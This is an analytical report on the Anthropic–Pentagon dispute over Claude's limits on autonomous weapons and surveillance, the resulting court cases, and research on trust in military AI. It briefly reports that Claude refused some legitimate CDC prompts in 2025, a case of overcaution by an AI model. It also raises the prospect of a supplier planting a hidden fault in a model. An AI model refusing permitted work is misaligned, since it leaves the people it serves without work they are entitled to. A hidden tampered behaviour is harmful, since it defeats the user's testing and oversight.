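American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, says the company was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The relationship went well at first, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also tested each new Claude model before using it, with prompts that imitated real tasks.

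Military users had looser rules than the public. They could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and in offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or "lethal autonomous warfare". These two limits existed only in the contract. Once Anthropic had handed over a model, the company could not alter it, switch it off or see what staff asked it. Anthropic was therefore in much the same position as DJI, and had far less control than SpaceX has over Starlink terminals.

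In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the limits on surveillance and autonomous warfare. The 9 January 2026 memo that set the 30-day criterion for new models also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon AI contract.

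Hegseth, the defense secretary, met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the term. If it refused, the Pentagon would either designate it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, and pointed out that the Pentagon was threatening both to treat Anthropic as a danger to national security and to treat Claude as essential to it.

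The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company. The war with Iran began the day after that, and the Pentagon used Claude in combat while calling Anthropic a national security risk.

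Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Anthropic's argument

Amodei's statement and emails contain an argument about autonomous weapons that runs roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic trains and tests Claude, so it knows how the model fails.
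2. Current frontier models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person.
3. Success in other military work, such as intelligence analysis and planning, does not show otherwise.
4. Mistakes could kill soldiers or civilians, and the guardrails that might prevent this do not exist yet.
5. A company should not knowingly supply a product for a use that puts those people at risk.

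Amodei never states the third premise, but his argument depends on it, because he touts the military's wide use of Claude in the same statement. It is also the best supported premise. A strike on the wrong building cannot be undone, while Claude's record in analysis comes from work with a different operational profile, where a person can usually catch an error and discard a bad summary.

A sound judgement about an autonomous weapon requires knowledge of both the model and the conditions of use. Anthropic probably knows more about the model and the Pentagon more about the conditions. In a January email to Michael, Amodei wrote that the company's proposals came from knowing the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", and said he did not want to second-guess the Pentagon on operations. Anthropic cannot see how military staff use Claude, while the Pentagon can test it on the scenarios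 it has in mind. Amodei says that Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on making the models more reliable, and that the Pentagon did not accept.

Amodei's statement supports the second premise without giving a failure rate or describing a test. This weakens his argument less than it seems to, because in safety engineering, whoever claims that a system is fit for a use has to produce the evidence. Anthropic did not have to prove that Claude would fail as a weapon, only to point out that nobody had shown it would work.

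The missing numbers matter more for deciding when the restriction should end. Amodei limited his claim to "today" and allowed that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence. A limit based on reliability should end once a model passes an agreed test. Anthropic has built more capable models since February, but it named no pass mark. It also told the California court that dropping its limits would contradict its "deeply held values", which suggests that a good test result might not have been enough.

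Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance mostly concerns gaps in the law. Amodei argued that the law has not caught up with AI's ability to assemble scattered data into a picture of anyone's life. Better models would make that problem worse, so they would not remove the need for the surveillance limit, as they might for the limit on autonomous weapons.

### The Pentagon's argument

The Pentagon's case draws on Hegseth's announcement, Michael's memo and the government's court filings:

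1. Elected leaders decide how American forces fight, within the law.
2. The law already limits what those forces may do with AI.
3. A supplier that adds its own limits gains a veto over military operations.
4. The supplier also trains every new version of its model, so it could build its preferences into the next one or withhold it.
5. Anthropic's behaviour made this a real danger.

Anthropic accepts the first premise. Amodei concedes in his statement that the Pentagon makes military decisions, and Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) agrees that the Pentagon may choose its contractors and negotiate its terms. The second premise is true, but it concerns what is permitted, and a law that forbids attacking a school doesn't show how often a model mistakes a school for a barracks. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, comes closer to addressing such errors, but the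 Pentagon can rewrite it without asking a supplier.

The best evidence for a veto is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. That would be a terrible arrangement for an officer facing incoming missiles. But a fixed exclusion causes commanders fewer problems than a case-by-case one, because they know about it in advance and can plan to use something else. Judge Lin, who decided the California case, found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in operational decisions.

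The exclusion also seems to have had little immediate practical effect. NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon had said it did not intend to use Claude for either disputed purpose. The Pentagon could still reasonably object to needing a company's consent if its plans changed. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that sided with the Pentagon, argues that the military is left uncertain about what it can count on when a supplier reserves control over lawful uses of a mission-critical product.

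In his memo, Michael originally made a much stronger version of the fourth premise, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic replied with evidence that it had no access to models after delivery, and the government offered no rebuttal. That left the possibility of a hidden change in a future version. Testing might well miss a fault designed to stay hidden, but any AI supplier could plant one, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other "black box" model.

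So the case against Anthropic in particular depended on the fifth premise. The government said that it "cannot trust Anthropic to ensure the integrity of its models", and gave several reasons:

- An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Media reports in the appeal record identify it as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).
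- In 2025 Claude had refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.
- Anthropic had criticised the Pentagon's position in the press during the negotiations.

None of these shows an attempt at sabotage. Amodei had told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the operation. The disease agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the refusals. But the refusals support a narrower worry, because safeguards designed for the public unintentionally interfered with legitimate government work.

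### Reliability and authority

Much of the public argument conflated whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons with who should decide whether it is used in them. Someone could think Claude is far too unreliable for this use and still believe the decision belongs to the Pentagon, or think Claude would do the job well and still believe Anthropic may refuse to sell it for that purpose.

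The Pentagon mostly argued about authority. Hegseth did not dispute the reliability claim at the February meeting, and the department would have demanded "any lawful use" whatever Claude's error rate was. Anthropic argued about reliability, but the contract term it wanted would also have settled the question of authority, at least for its own product. As a result, a year of negotiation and litigation produced almost no new evidence about whether a frontier model can select targets safely.

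The Air Force's tankers have a civil certificate for stated conditions of use, but no regulator certifies language models for use in weapons. Anthropic was using a contract to set such conditions instead, and that contract lasts only as long as both sides want to keep it.

### What the courts decided

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, so on 9 March the company sued in two courts. The definitions in those laws explain much of why the two cases had different results.

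| | California district court | D.C. Circuit appeals court |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Feared conduct | Sabotage or other subversion of a system | Manipulation that could deny a product's function |
| Result | Designation unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Designation upheld 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

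Judge Lin had blocked the measures in March, and in August she ruled that they were illegal retaliation for Anthropic's public statements. She also found that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond, and that the law in her case was aimed at covert attacks, not the open refusal of a contract term. The government's own conduct counted against it, such as the National Security Agency reportedly having begun to use Anthropic's new Mythos model after the designation. But Judge Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose another AI supplier.

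The D.C. Circuit had refused in April to suspend the other designation. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the supply of AI during a war. In September the majority held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic had said it had no remote kill switch, but Katsas answered that the company shapes Claude whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on systems "trapped in amber".

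The two courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted. Judge Lin found that the Pentagon was punishing criticism, while the D.C. Circuit's majority found that it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term. They are closer on the law than the results suggest, since the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower definition. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for an autonomous weapon.

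A developer that trains a model to refuse dangerous requests can present that training to a hospital or a bank as evidence of safety. Under the majority's reading of the law in the September ruling, the same training could count as manipulation if it might stop the model from doing something the military wants. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law was never meant to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront" enforcement of limits on use.

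On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably grant it, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Anthropic therefore entered December with one designation struck down and the other still in force.

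### What the other suppliers accepted

In May 2026, the Pentagon opened its most highly classified networks to more AI suppliers. If officials followed the January memo, all of the contracts from that month allow any lawful use. Under such a contract, the limits on how a model can be used change whenever the law does, and the supplier has no say. Anthropic's old terms would have kept Claude out of autonomous weapons even if Congress and the Pentagon had removed every other obstacle.

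A lawful-use clause can coexist with other safeguards. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, and OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that later leaked, Amodei called it "safety theater". His description deserves some scepticism because he was writing about a rival that had just taken Anthropic's place. A technical safeguard can be stronger than a contract term because it works without anyone going to court, but it can be much weaker if the customer can turn it off.

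Hegseth told Anthropic in February that other suppliers had never raised its concerns. Their silence is poor evidence that they think their models are ready for autonomous weapons. They may have assumed the Pentagon would never try to use them that way, or decided that the customer was responsible. Since March they have also known that refusing can be expensive. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. Henderson warned that Anthropic's replacement would face the same choice between accepting the Pentagon's demands and becoming a national security threat.

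### Replacing Claude

In early March the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By June it was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved, and the Maven work months earlier, according to Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026). On 6 October the Korean news site iNews24, citing the BBC, reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, later than planned because so many systems contained it. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that month that the change had not affected operations, according to Stan's *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (2026).

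Claude had the only wartime record of any frontier model on those networks. If the Pentagon had trusted Claude itself because of how it had performed, replacing it would have meant giving up that record. The department seems to have credited the record to Maven, or to frontier models in general. Michael, who was hardly neutral, said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok "way faster", but neither remark was about errors. A smooth replacement may mean that the new models are just as accurate, or that nobody is counting mistakes closely enough to notice a difference.

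Distrust of the company explains more, but not everything. Other parts of the government adopted Mythos while the Pentagon was removing Claude. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department also told the California court that the designation at issue there would not stop a contractor from using Claude, under a general licence, to write software for a national security system. Unless the Pentagon separately forbade this, code written by Claude could have gone into a military system that was not allowed to contain Claude, which is odd if the fear was that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

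A disagreement over contract terms best explains the dispute. The Pentagon had accepted the same two limits for nearly two years while clearing and praising Anthropic, and the conflict began only after it demanded their removal. The dispute then damaged trust in the company, and a signed agreement might not have repaired the relationship, because the government argued in court that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. The model's performance played little part in the dispute or the loss of trust.

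Individual users can also be loyal to the features around a model. One official told Vincent that they pay for Claude at home and finish in 20 minutes what would take four hours on government systems. The official blamed features the government systems lack, such as the ability to build agents or connect the AI to an inbox, so the comparison is more between two set-ups than between two models.

Michael also said that having depended on a single model was a mistake, whoever made it. Having several suppliers limits the harm if one refuses a contract term or falls behind. But it also spreads military experience across more models, each of which fails in its own way and needs its own tests.

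## Experiments on how people carry trust from one task to another

People who like an AI model at home may expect it to do well at work too, and researchers have measured such expectations directly. Some show people a machine doing one job and ask how much they would trust it with another. Others give people a machine's advice and record whether they follow it.

### What 32 people learned from watching a robot

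Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, recruited 32 people, with an average age of 24, on a university campus. The volunteers watched two machines. One was a real robot with a single arm, which picked up objects such as a lemon or a glass cup and moved around a mock studio flat. The other was a driverless car in a virtual-reality simulation, which parked and dealt with junctions, roundabouts and lane merges. The procedure was the same for both:

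1. Volunteers sorted 12 tasks by type and by how difficult they seemed.
2. They rated, from 1 to 7, their trust that the machine could do three of the tasks.
3. They watched it attempt two tasks of one type and difficulty. It either succeeded at both or failed at both.
4. They rated their trust in the tasks they had watched and rated the original three again.

After the household demonstrations, people's trust in the robot on the task they had watched differed by an average of 0.28 points from their trust in it on another task of the same type, and by 1.78 points from their trust in it on a task of a different type. Watching the robot succeed or fail still changed their trust in it on the different type of task. People who saw it pick up a bottle changed their minds about whether it could cross a room, although it used separate software for the two skills.

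Task difficulty also affected how much trust carried over. When the simulated car succeeded, trust in an easier task differed from trust in the watched one by 1.25 points, while trust in a harder task differed by 2.43. People reasonably assumed that a car that could manage a busy roundabout could manage an empty one, but were less ready to assume the reverse. After a failure, distrust seemed to spread more readily to harder tasks than to easier ones, but that result was too uncertain to rely on.

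This caution about harder tasks would protect soldiers only if they recognised the military task as harder. A soldier who sees translating a checkpoint conversation as no different from other translation work would have no reason to be more cautious.

### Trust as a function of the task

Earlier models often treated a person's trust in a robot as a single number. Soh and colleagues treat it as a function, τ(x), which gives a level of trust between 0 and 1 for each task x. Watching the robot do one task changes the whole function, but changes it most for tasks that seem similar. In one version of the model, the similarity between tasks x and x′ is

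k(x, x′) = exp(−d²)

where d is the distance between the tasks on a kind of mental map, which the researchers estimate from people's ratings. Each task has an underlying score, which the model converts into a level of trust. After one demonstration, the score for another task moves k times as far as the score for the task people watched. If d is 0.5, k is about 0.78 and most of the change carries over. If d is 2, k is about 0.02 and almost none does.

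The distance between two tasks is the same in both directions, so it can't explain why trust spreads more easily to easier tasks. The model accounts for this by assigning a lower starting score to tasks that people expect to be difficult, so those tasks need more evidence to reach the same level of trust.

These models predicted trust better than the single-number models did, even for tasks and people that were not in their training data. The only information they were given about each task was a short description, such as "Pick and place a glass cup". The wording alone therefore predicted a good deal about how trust would spread. This should worry a military buyer, because the same phrase, such as "translate speech", can describe work at a hotel desk and at a checkpoint.

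The volunteers also completed a standard questionnaire about their general trust in the robot. Their answers correlated strongly with their trust in it on tasks like those they had seen (0.93 to 0.94), but much less with their trust in it on a different type of task (0.5 to 0.6). An army that surveys operators before fielding a system, as Plummer proposes, should therefore ask about each task separately.

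### Familiarity with AI and support for its use

Most people form their opinion of AI from everyday life, not from demonstrations. For *Adopting AI* (2023), Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about four uses of autonomous AI. Respondents rated their support from 1 to 4. In 2020, the researchers also scored respondents' familiarity with AI from 0 to 5, based on whether they used it at home or work, whether they thought of film and music recommendations as algorithms, and how they answered two knowledge questions.

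| Use | Average support, 2018 | Average support, 2020 | Extra support per step of familiarity, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars | 2.35 | 2.41 | 0.09 |
| Surgery | 2.48 | 2.37 | 0.10 |
| Cyber defence | 2.57 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Weapons | 2.20 | 2.03 | No clear effect (−0.01) |

Horowitz and colleagues report that going from low to high familiarity increased support by 9 per cent for cars, 10 per cent for surgery and 6 per cent for cyber defence. Their regression tables, which cover 886 people, suggest that the increases were instead 0.09, 0.10 and 0.06 points for each step in familiarity. If so, going from no familiarity to the maximum would add about half a point for cars and surgery and 0.3 points for cyber defence. For weapons, the 95 per cent confidence interval is roughly −0.07 to 0.04 points per step, so an effect as large as the other three estimates is unlikely.

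Using AI was more closely associated with support for it than understanding it was. People who did better on the knowledge questions were no more supportive of any of the four uses, and they were less supportive of weapons. The questions may have been too hard to measure knowledge well. Still, the result casts some doubt on the idea that trust in AI mainly reflects an understanding of it.

People's habits of delegating also seemed to matter. Among respondents who had never used a ride-hailing app, 42 per cent supported driverless cars, compared with more than 60 per cent of those who had. Horowitz and colleagues suggest that people who already let a stranger drive them find it easier to let a machine drive them. Respondents with military service were no more supportive of AI weapons or cyber defence than other respondents, even though officers delegate constantly and so might also be expected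 to find it easier to delegate to a machine.

Opinion about weapons depended more on their purpose. Average support rose to 2.31 when the question specified a mission highly important to national security. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2015 American experiment that found 61 per cent support for autonomous weapons when researchers presented them as protecting American soldiers and working better than the alternatives, but 41 per cent when they presented them as offensive and no more effective. People may therefore accept a weapon because they think it is needed, without much trust in the technology.

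### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should override it. People can show it by following bad advice or by failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's advice when the evidence favours taking it.

Trusting automation too much or too little can kill people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. Faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed, as did an established practice of defaulting to its automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of aversion to automation from 1988. In its account, the combat system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft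 as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, using features such as the shape of its tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of seven or ten seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The experimenters varied three things at random:

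- whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst;
- whether the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" for the task or was still being tested;
- whether the advice was right.

Reliance on the AI rose with familiarity and then fell. The chance that people changed their answer after its advice was 19 per cent for the least familiar, 29 per cent for the moderately familiar and 22 per cent for the most familiar. A broader measure, which added knowledge and experience, followed a similar pattern, at 20, 25 and 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

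A changed answer shows reliance on the AI, and it is a mistake only if the AI was wrong. People with more background in AI seem to have used it better. Among those who had done badly in practice, the share of changes that were correct rose from about 50 per cent to nearly 70 per cent as background increased. The estimates for experts are uncertain, though, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

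People with above-average trust in AI changed their answers more often when they read that the AI adviser had been extensively tested, but reading this made little difference to people with below-average trust. An army could therefore test a system thoroughly and still find that its more sceptical soldiers ignored the results.

### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets, and 236 completed the task. The researchers compared these 236 with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had been to university.

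In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the public did so in 9.0 per cent. Looking only at trials with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent.

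The two groups scored almost the same on aversion, rejecting correct advice in 44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials. These figures are probably much too high. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have received AI advice about 524 times in total. The analysis covers 516 trials, so it seems to include nearly all of them, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who was right at first and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it, not because they distrust the AI.

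Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the comparison group. This is encouraging because it suggests that future officers care about evidence. However, the cadets saw no test results, only a sentence saying that the testing had taken place "under these conditions". The evidence for a commercial product usually comes from other conditions, and the experiment did not examine whether cadets would notice the difference.

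It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the comparison group and had military training, but they also took part three years later and had much better practice scores. The researchers adjusted for the practice scores, but they could not separate the effect of training from the effects of other differences between the groups.

### Higher standards for machines

People often demand more of a machine than of a person. In the nine-country experiment, a human analyst with extensive testing and training persuaded more people than an AI described the same way. When both were still being tested, the AI persuaded more people, perhaps because people expect an unfinished program to make fewer mistakes than an untrained person. Horowitz and Kahn also cite research in which people distrusted a system more after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable.

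The largest recent military study had similar results. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of a real AI targeting aid and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from human officers than when it came from the AI, especially if the strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Shereshevsky summarizes the work in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), reporting that more detailed information removed the difference and that the researchers found no automation bias.

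That is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically defer to AI. But the comparison measures only relative trust, so participants could have trusted both sources too much. The extra detail may have helped them check the recommendation, or it may only have reassured them. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which explanations that were too simple or too demanding made misplaced trust more likely.

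The staff who over-relied on Maven before the Minab school strike seem to have taken the lack of a warning from the system as reassurance that their information was current. The aircraft task could not detect this mistake, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice. The Israeli result therefore need not conflict with the over-reliance on Maven, since soldiers may well question a machine that recommends a strike and still assume that it would have warned them if something were wrong.

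People hold machines to a higher standard than they hold other people, which makes trust harder to transfer. Even a system with a better civilian record than humans, such as Waymo's, might struggle to win soldiers' confidence, and could lose it after one visible failure.

### Whether the older results still hold

The American surveys and the nine-country experiment date from before chatbots became common. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

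Consistent with an older finding, the fully autonomous lethal system was the least popular use in every country. Even so, average support for it fell below the middle of the scale only in Britain. Jungherr and colleagues caution that they described a defensive system and that people would probably be more hostile to an offensive one.

The separation between weapons and other uses of AI looks weaker than it did in 2020. Each extra point in people's rating of AI's benefits to society was associated with 0.45 points more support for military AI overall. Belief in those benefits was also the best predictor of support for the autonomous lethal system, and its association with support was about four times as strong as that of moral opposition to such weapons.

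This does not quite contradict the earlier surveys, which measured familiarity, because someone can use AI every day and still think it harms society. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that experience with "smart toasters" might shape opinion more than fear of killer robots, but they measured beliefs about AI, not experience with it. More everyday use would increase support for military AI only if it also convinced people that AI was beneficial.

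People who saw greater risks in AI were also more supportive of its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some people may want their own country to have a technology because they think it is dangerous. Alternatively, some respondents may give high scores to most questions, which would make support appear to rise with belief in both benefits and risks.

There is less new evidence about automation bias. Kahn and colleagues compared cadets' answers from 2025 with the public's answers from 2022, assuming that the average person still knows little about AI. That assumption is doubtful now that so many people use chatbots. If the curve from the nine-country experiment is right, more exposure would make complete beginners rely on AI more and people with moderate experience rely on it less, so overall reliance could rise or fall.

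*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) studies what makes American officers trust AI in strategic decisions, but it uses officers' answers from October 2023, according to *AI, Trust, and the War-Room* (2025), a conference abstract of the same work.

### From stated trust to a fielding decision

The participants in these experiments were students, cadets and members of the public, not procurement officials. They answered questions about robots and aircraft, and nobody's life or career depended on the result. Procurement officials also have to follow orders from above, such as the Pentagon's 30-day criterion for new models, and may never use the product they buy.

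Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve systems they do not trust. An officer might do so because the enemy has a similar system or because the alternative is worse. Lushenko (2024), in *Trust but verify*, reports that service members doubted the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a major power. Their trust depended on the machine's technical specifications, how effective they thought it was, and regulatory oversight.

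Soldiers' trust matters more after the purchase, when they decide whether to use the system. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations that recorded how people acted when they faced moral decisions about lethal force with an AI aid. The results suggested that people may sometimes disregard the aid's information entirely. An army could therefore field a system because of its civilian record and gain very little from it.

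None of these experiments directly tested the move from civilian to military use. Horowitz and Kahn suggest adding a civilian scenario to their aircraft task so that researchers could compare it with the military one. A study of procurement could go further by showing acquisition officers the same product with a civilian record, a military trial record or both, and asking what other tests they would require before fielding it.

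## What the cases imply for autonomous weapons

The seven earlier cases come closer than the experiments to following a product from civilian customers to a battlefield. The table compares the cases using the five questions the officer at the checkpoint could ask about a translation app.

| Case | Assurance before the transfer | What changed | Who checked again | Rules that survived | What happened |
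|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herbicides | Registration for farms and roadsides, on thin evidence | Dose, method, people exposed | The military, for leaf loss; a civilian agency, for birth defects | No civilian dose limits | Dioxin exposure; 2,4,5-T suspended in 1970 |
| Electronics | Chips: a large record in cars. Yorktown: office use of Windows | Chips: temperature, storage. Yorktown: new control software | Chips: Army, contractors, laboratories. Yorktown: Navy testers | Civilian standards, in place of many military ones | Chips mostly succeeded; the Yorktown lost propulsion |
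| Tankers | FAA certificate for safe flight | Refuelling equipment, heavier use | FAA and Air Force; independent test report delayed | FAA rules on design, parts and repairs | In service with faulty cameras and boom |
| Consumer drones | Nothing formal; wide consumer use | Jamming, gunfire, added weapons | Crews, in combat | Makers' bans, mostly unenforceable | Very useful, with heavy losses |
| Driverless cars | Crash records from a few American cities | Rough ground, poor satellite signals | US Army, through a prototype | No public account | No published military failure rate |
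| Language models | Developers' safety tests; few error counts | Classified data, targeting work | Pentagon, with much of the public evidence about data security | Developers' terms, mainly where they run the service | Heavy use in Iran; error rates unpublished |
| Anthropic dispute | Nearly two years of classified use, none in autonomous weapons | The contract terms | Pentagon, for each new version of Claude | Two limits, until the Pentagon rejected them | The Pentagon replaced Claude |

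### What separates good transfers from bad ones

The similarity between civilian and military conditions explains more of these results than any other factor. Heat, damp and vibration act on a plastic chip in much the same way in a car and in a missile, whereas spraying a strip under a power line has little in common with spraying a populated country from formations of aircraft. But when conditions are similar, a bad civilian record carries over as well as a good one. The dioxin in 2,4,5-T would have reached Vietnam even if the aircraft had sprayed at the doses used in the United States. Conditions can also look more alike than they are. The KC-46 tanker's auxiliary power unit does much the same job as it would on an airliner, yet it failed unexpectedly under heavier military use.

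Military users can sometimes create conditions similar to those of a product's civilian use. Ukraine's planners did this in Operation Spider's Web, where the ArduPilot software ran in conditions not far from those a hobbyist with a poor connection would face. Commanders who cannot change a product may still be able to choose a mission that suits it.

Retesting is a safeguard only if it covers the conditions most likely to cause a failure. The Army's Panama trial of plastic chips covered them, but the Navy's trials of the Yorktown and the early herbicide trials did not.

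Dividing assurance by function, as the FAA and the Air Force do with the tanker, makes it easier to see which functions the civilian evidence covers. But the division did not give the tanker a working camera system, and some of the aircraft's faults were on the civil side. A fault can also spread from one function to another, as it did on the Yorktown.

A maker's continuing control over its product mostly affects whose rules govern its use, and has much less to do with whether it works in war. SpaceX could disconnect unregistered Starlink terminals, but DJI could do little about a drone it had already sold. American policy now treats such control as a danger. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially modify it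 without the government's knowledge and approval. Requiring approval for updates could improve safety by letting the Pentagon keep using the version it had tested. But the policy leaves developers little means of enforcing their use restrictions except a contract, which the Pentagon can refuse to sign.

No single factor was enough for success. The chips did well because engineers could identify and test for the conditions that use in cars didn't cover, and because a buyer could reject a bad part at little cost. Rejecting a tanker was much harder, and the Air Force eventually accepted it with the camera fault unresolved.

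Seven cases are too few to show how often transfers succeed. Most of them are American, and several involve the same buyer. Failures are also better documented than successes. The Yorktown failure led to an inquiry and a public dispute, while a system that works gives no one a reason to investigate. The cases also leave out products that failed a trial and were never fielded, although these may be the best examples of careful buying. Among the AI cases, failures may instead be underrepresented, because armed forces keep many of them secret.

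### A worked example: one drone, four functions

Suppose an army wants a small drone that flies to an area, finds vehicles, identifies the military ones and attacks them without human approval. The army can buy many of the parts. A delivery company sells the aircraft and its autopilot, and a traffic-monitoring company sells a program that counts and classifies vehicles from the air. Both products have long civilian records with few failures.

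| Function | Commercial record that bears on it | What is missing | Test that would supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly to the area | Delivery flights | Jamming, false satellite signals, gunfire | Flights against a team that tries to jam and mislead the drone |
| Recognise vehicles | Error counts from traffic monitoring | Camouflage, smoke, wrecks, decoys | Flights over real vehicles and decoys, using the drone's own camera |
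| Tell military from civilian | Almost none | Evidence about who is using a vehicle, and for what | Trials with civilian vehicles that look military, and the reverse |
| Attack | Accuracy of parcel drops | Moving targets, the warhead, calling off an attack | Live firing, in which testers order some attacks to stop |

The flight record is the most useful of the four. It can show that the motors, batteries and ordinary navigation are dependable, which lets the army spend most of its flight trials on jamming. But a navigation error that would lose a delivery company one parcel could become a targeting error in a weapon. If a false signal shifts the drone's calculated position by ten kilometres, it could attack a lorry outside the area the commander approved.

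To judge a vehicle-recognition system, the army needs error counts from conditions like its own. The size of a company's database can't replace them. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, describe how Clearview AI offered Ukraine its face-recognition system. Clearview says it has collected 10 billion images, including 2 billion from Russian social media, but Wood and colleagues consider the system's overall reliability unclear.

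Commercial AI systems have almost no record of telling military vehicles from civilian ones because hardly any civilian customer needs them to. A road authority wants to know whether a vehicle is a bus or a lorry, but it has no reason to ask whether the bus is carrying commuters or troops, and a camera often couldn't tell. The same pickup might carry fighters in the morning and vegetables in the afternoon. The law of war also protects some military vehicles, such as ambulances, so correctly identifying a vehicle as military does not settle whether the drone may attack it.

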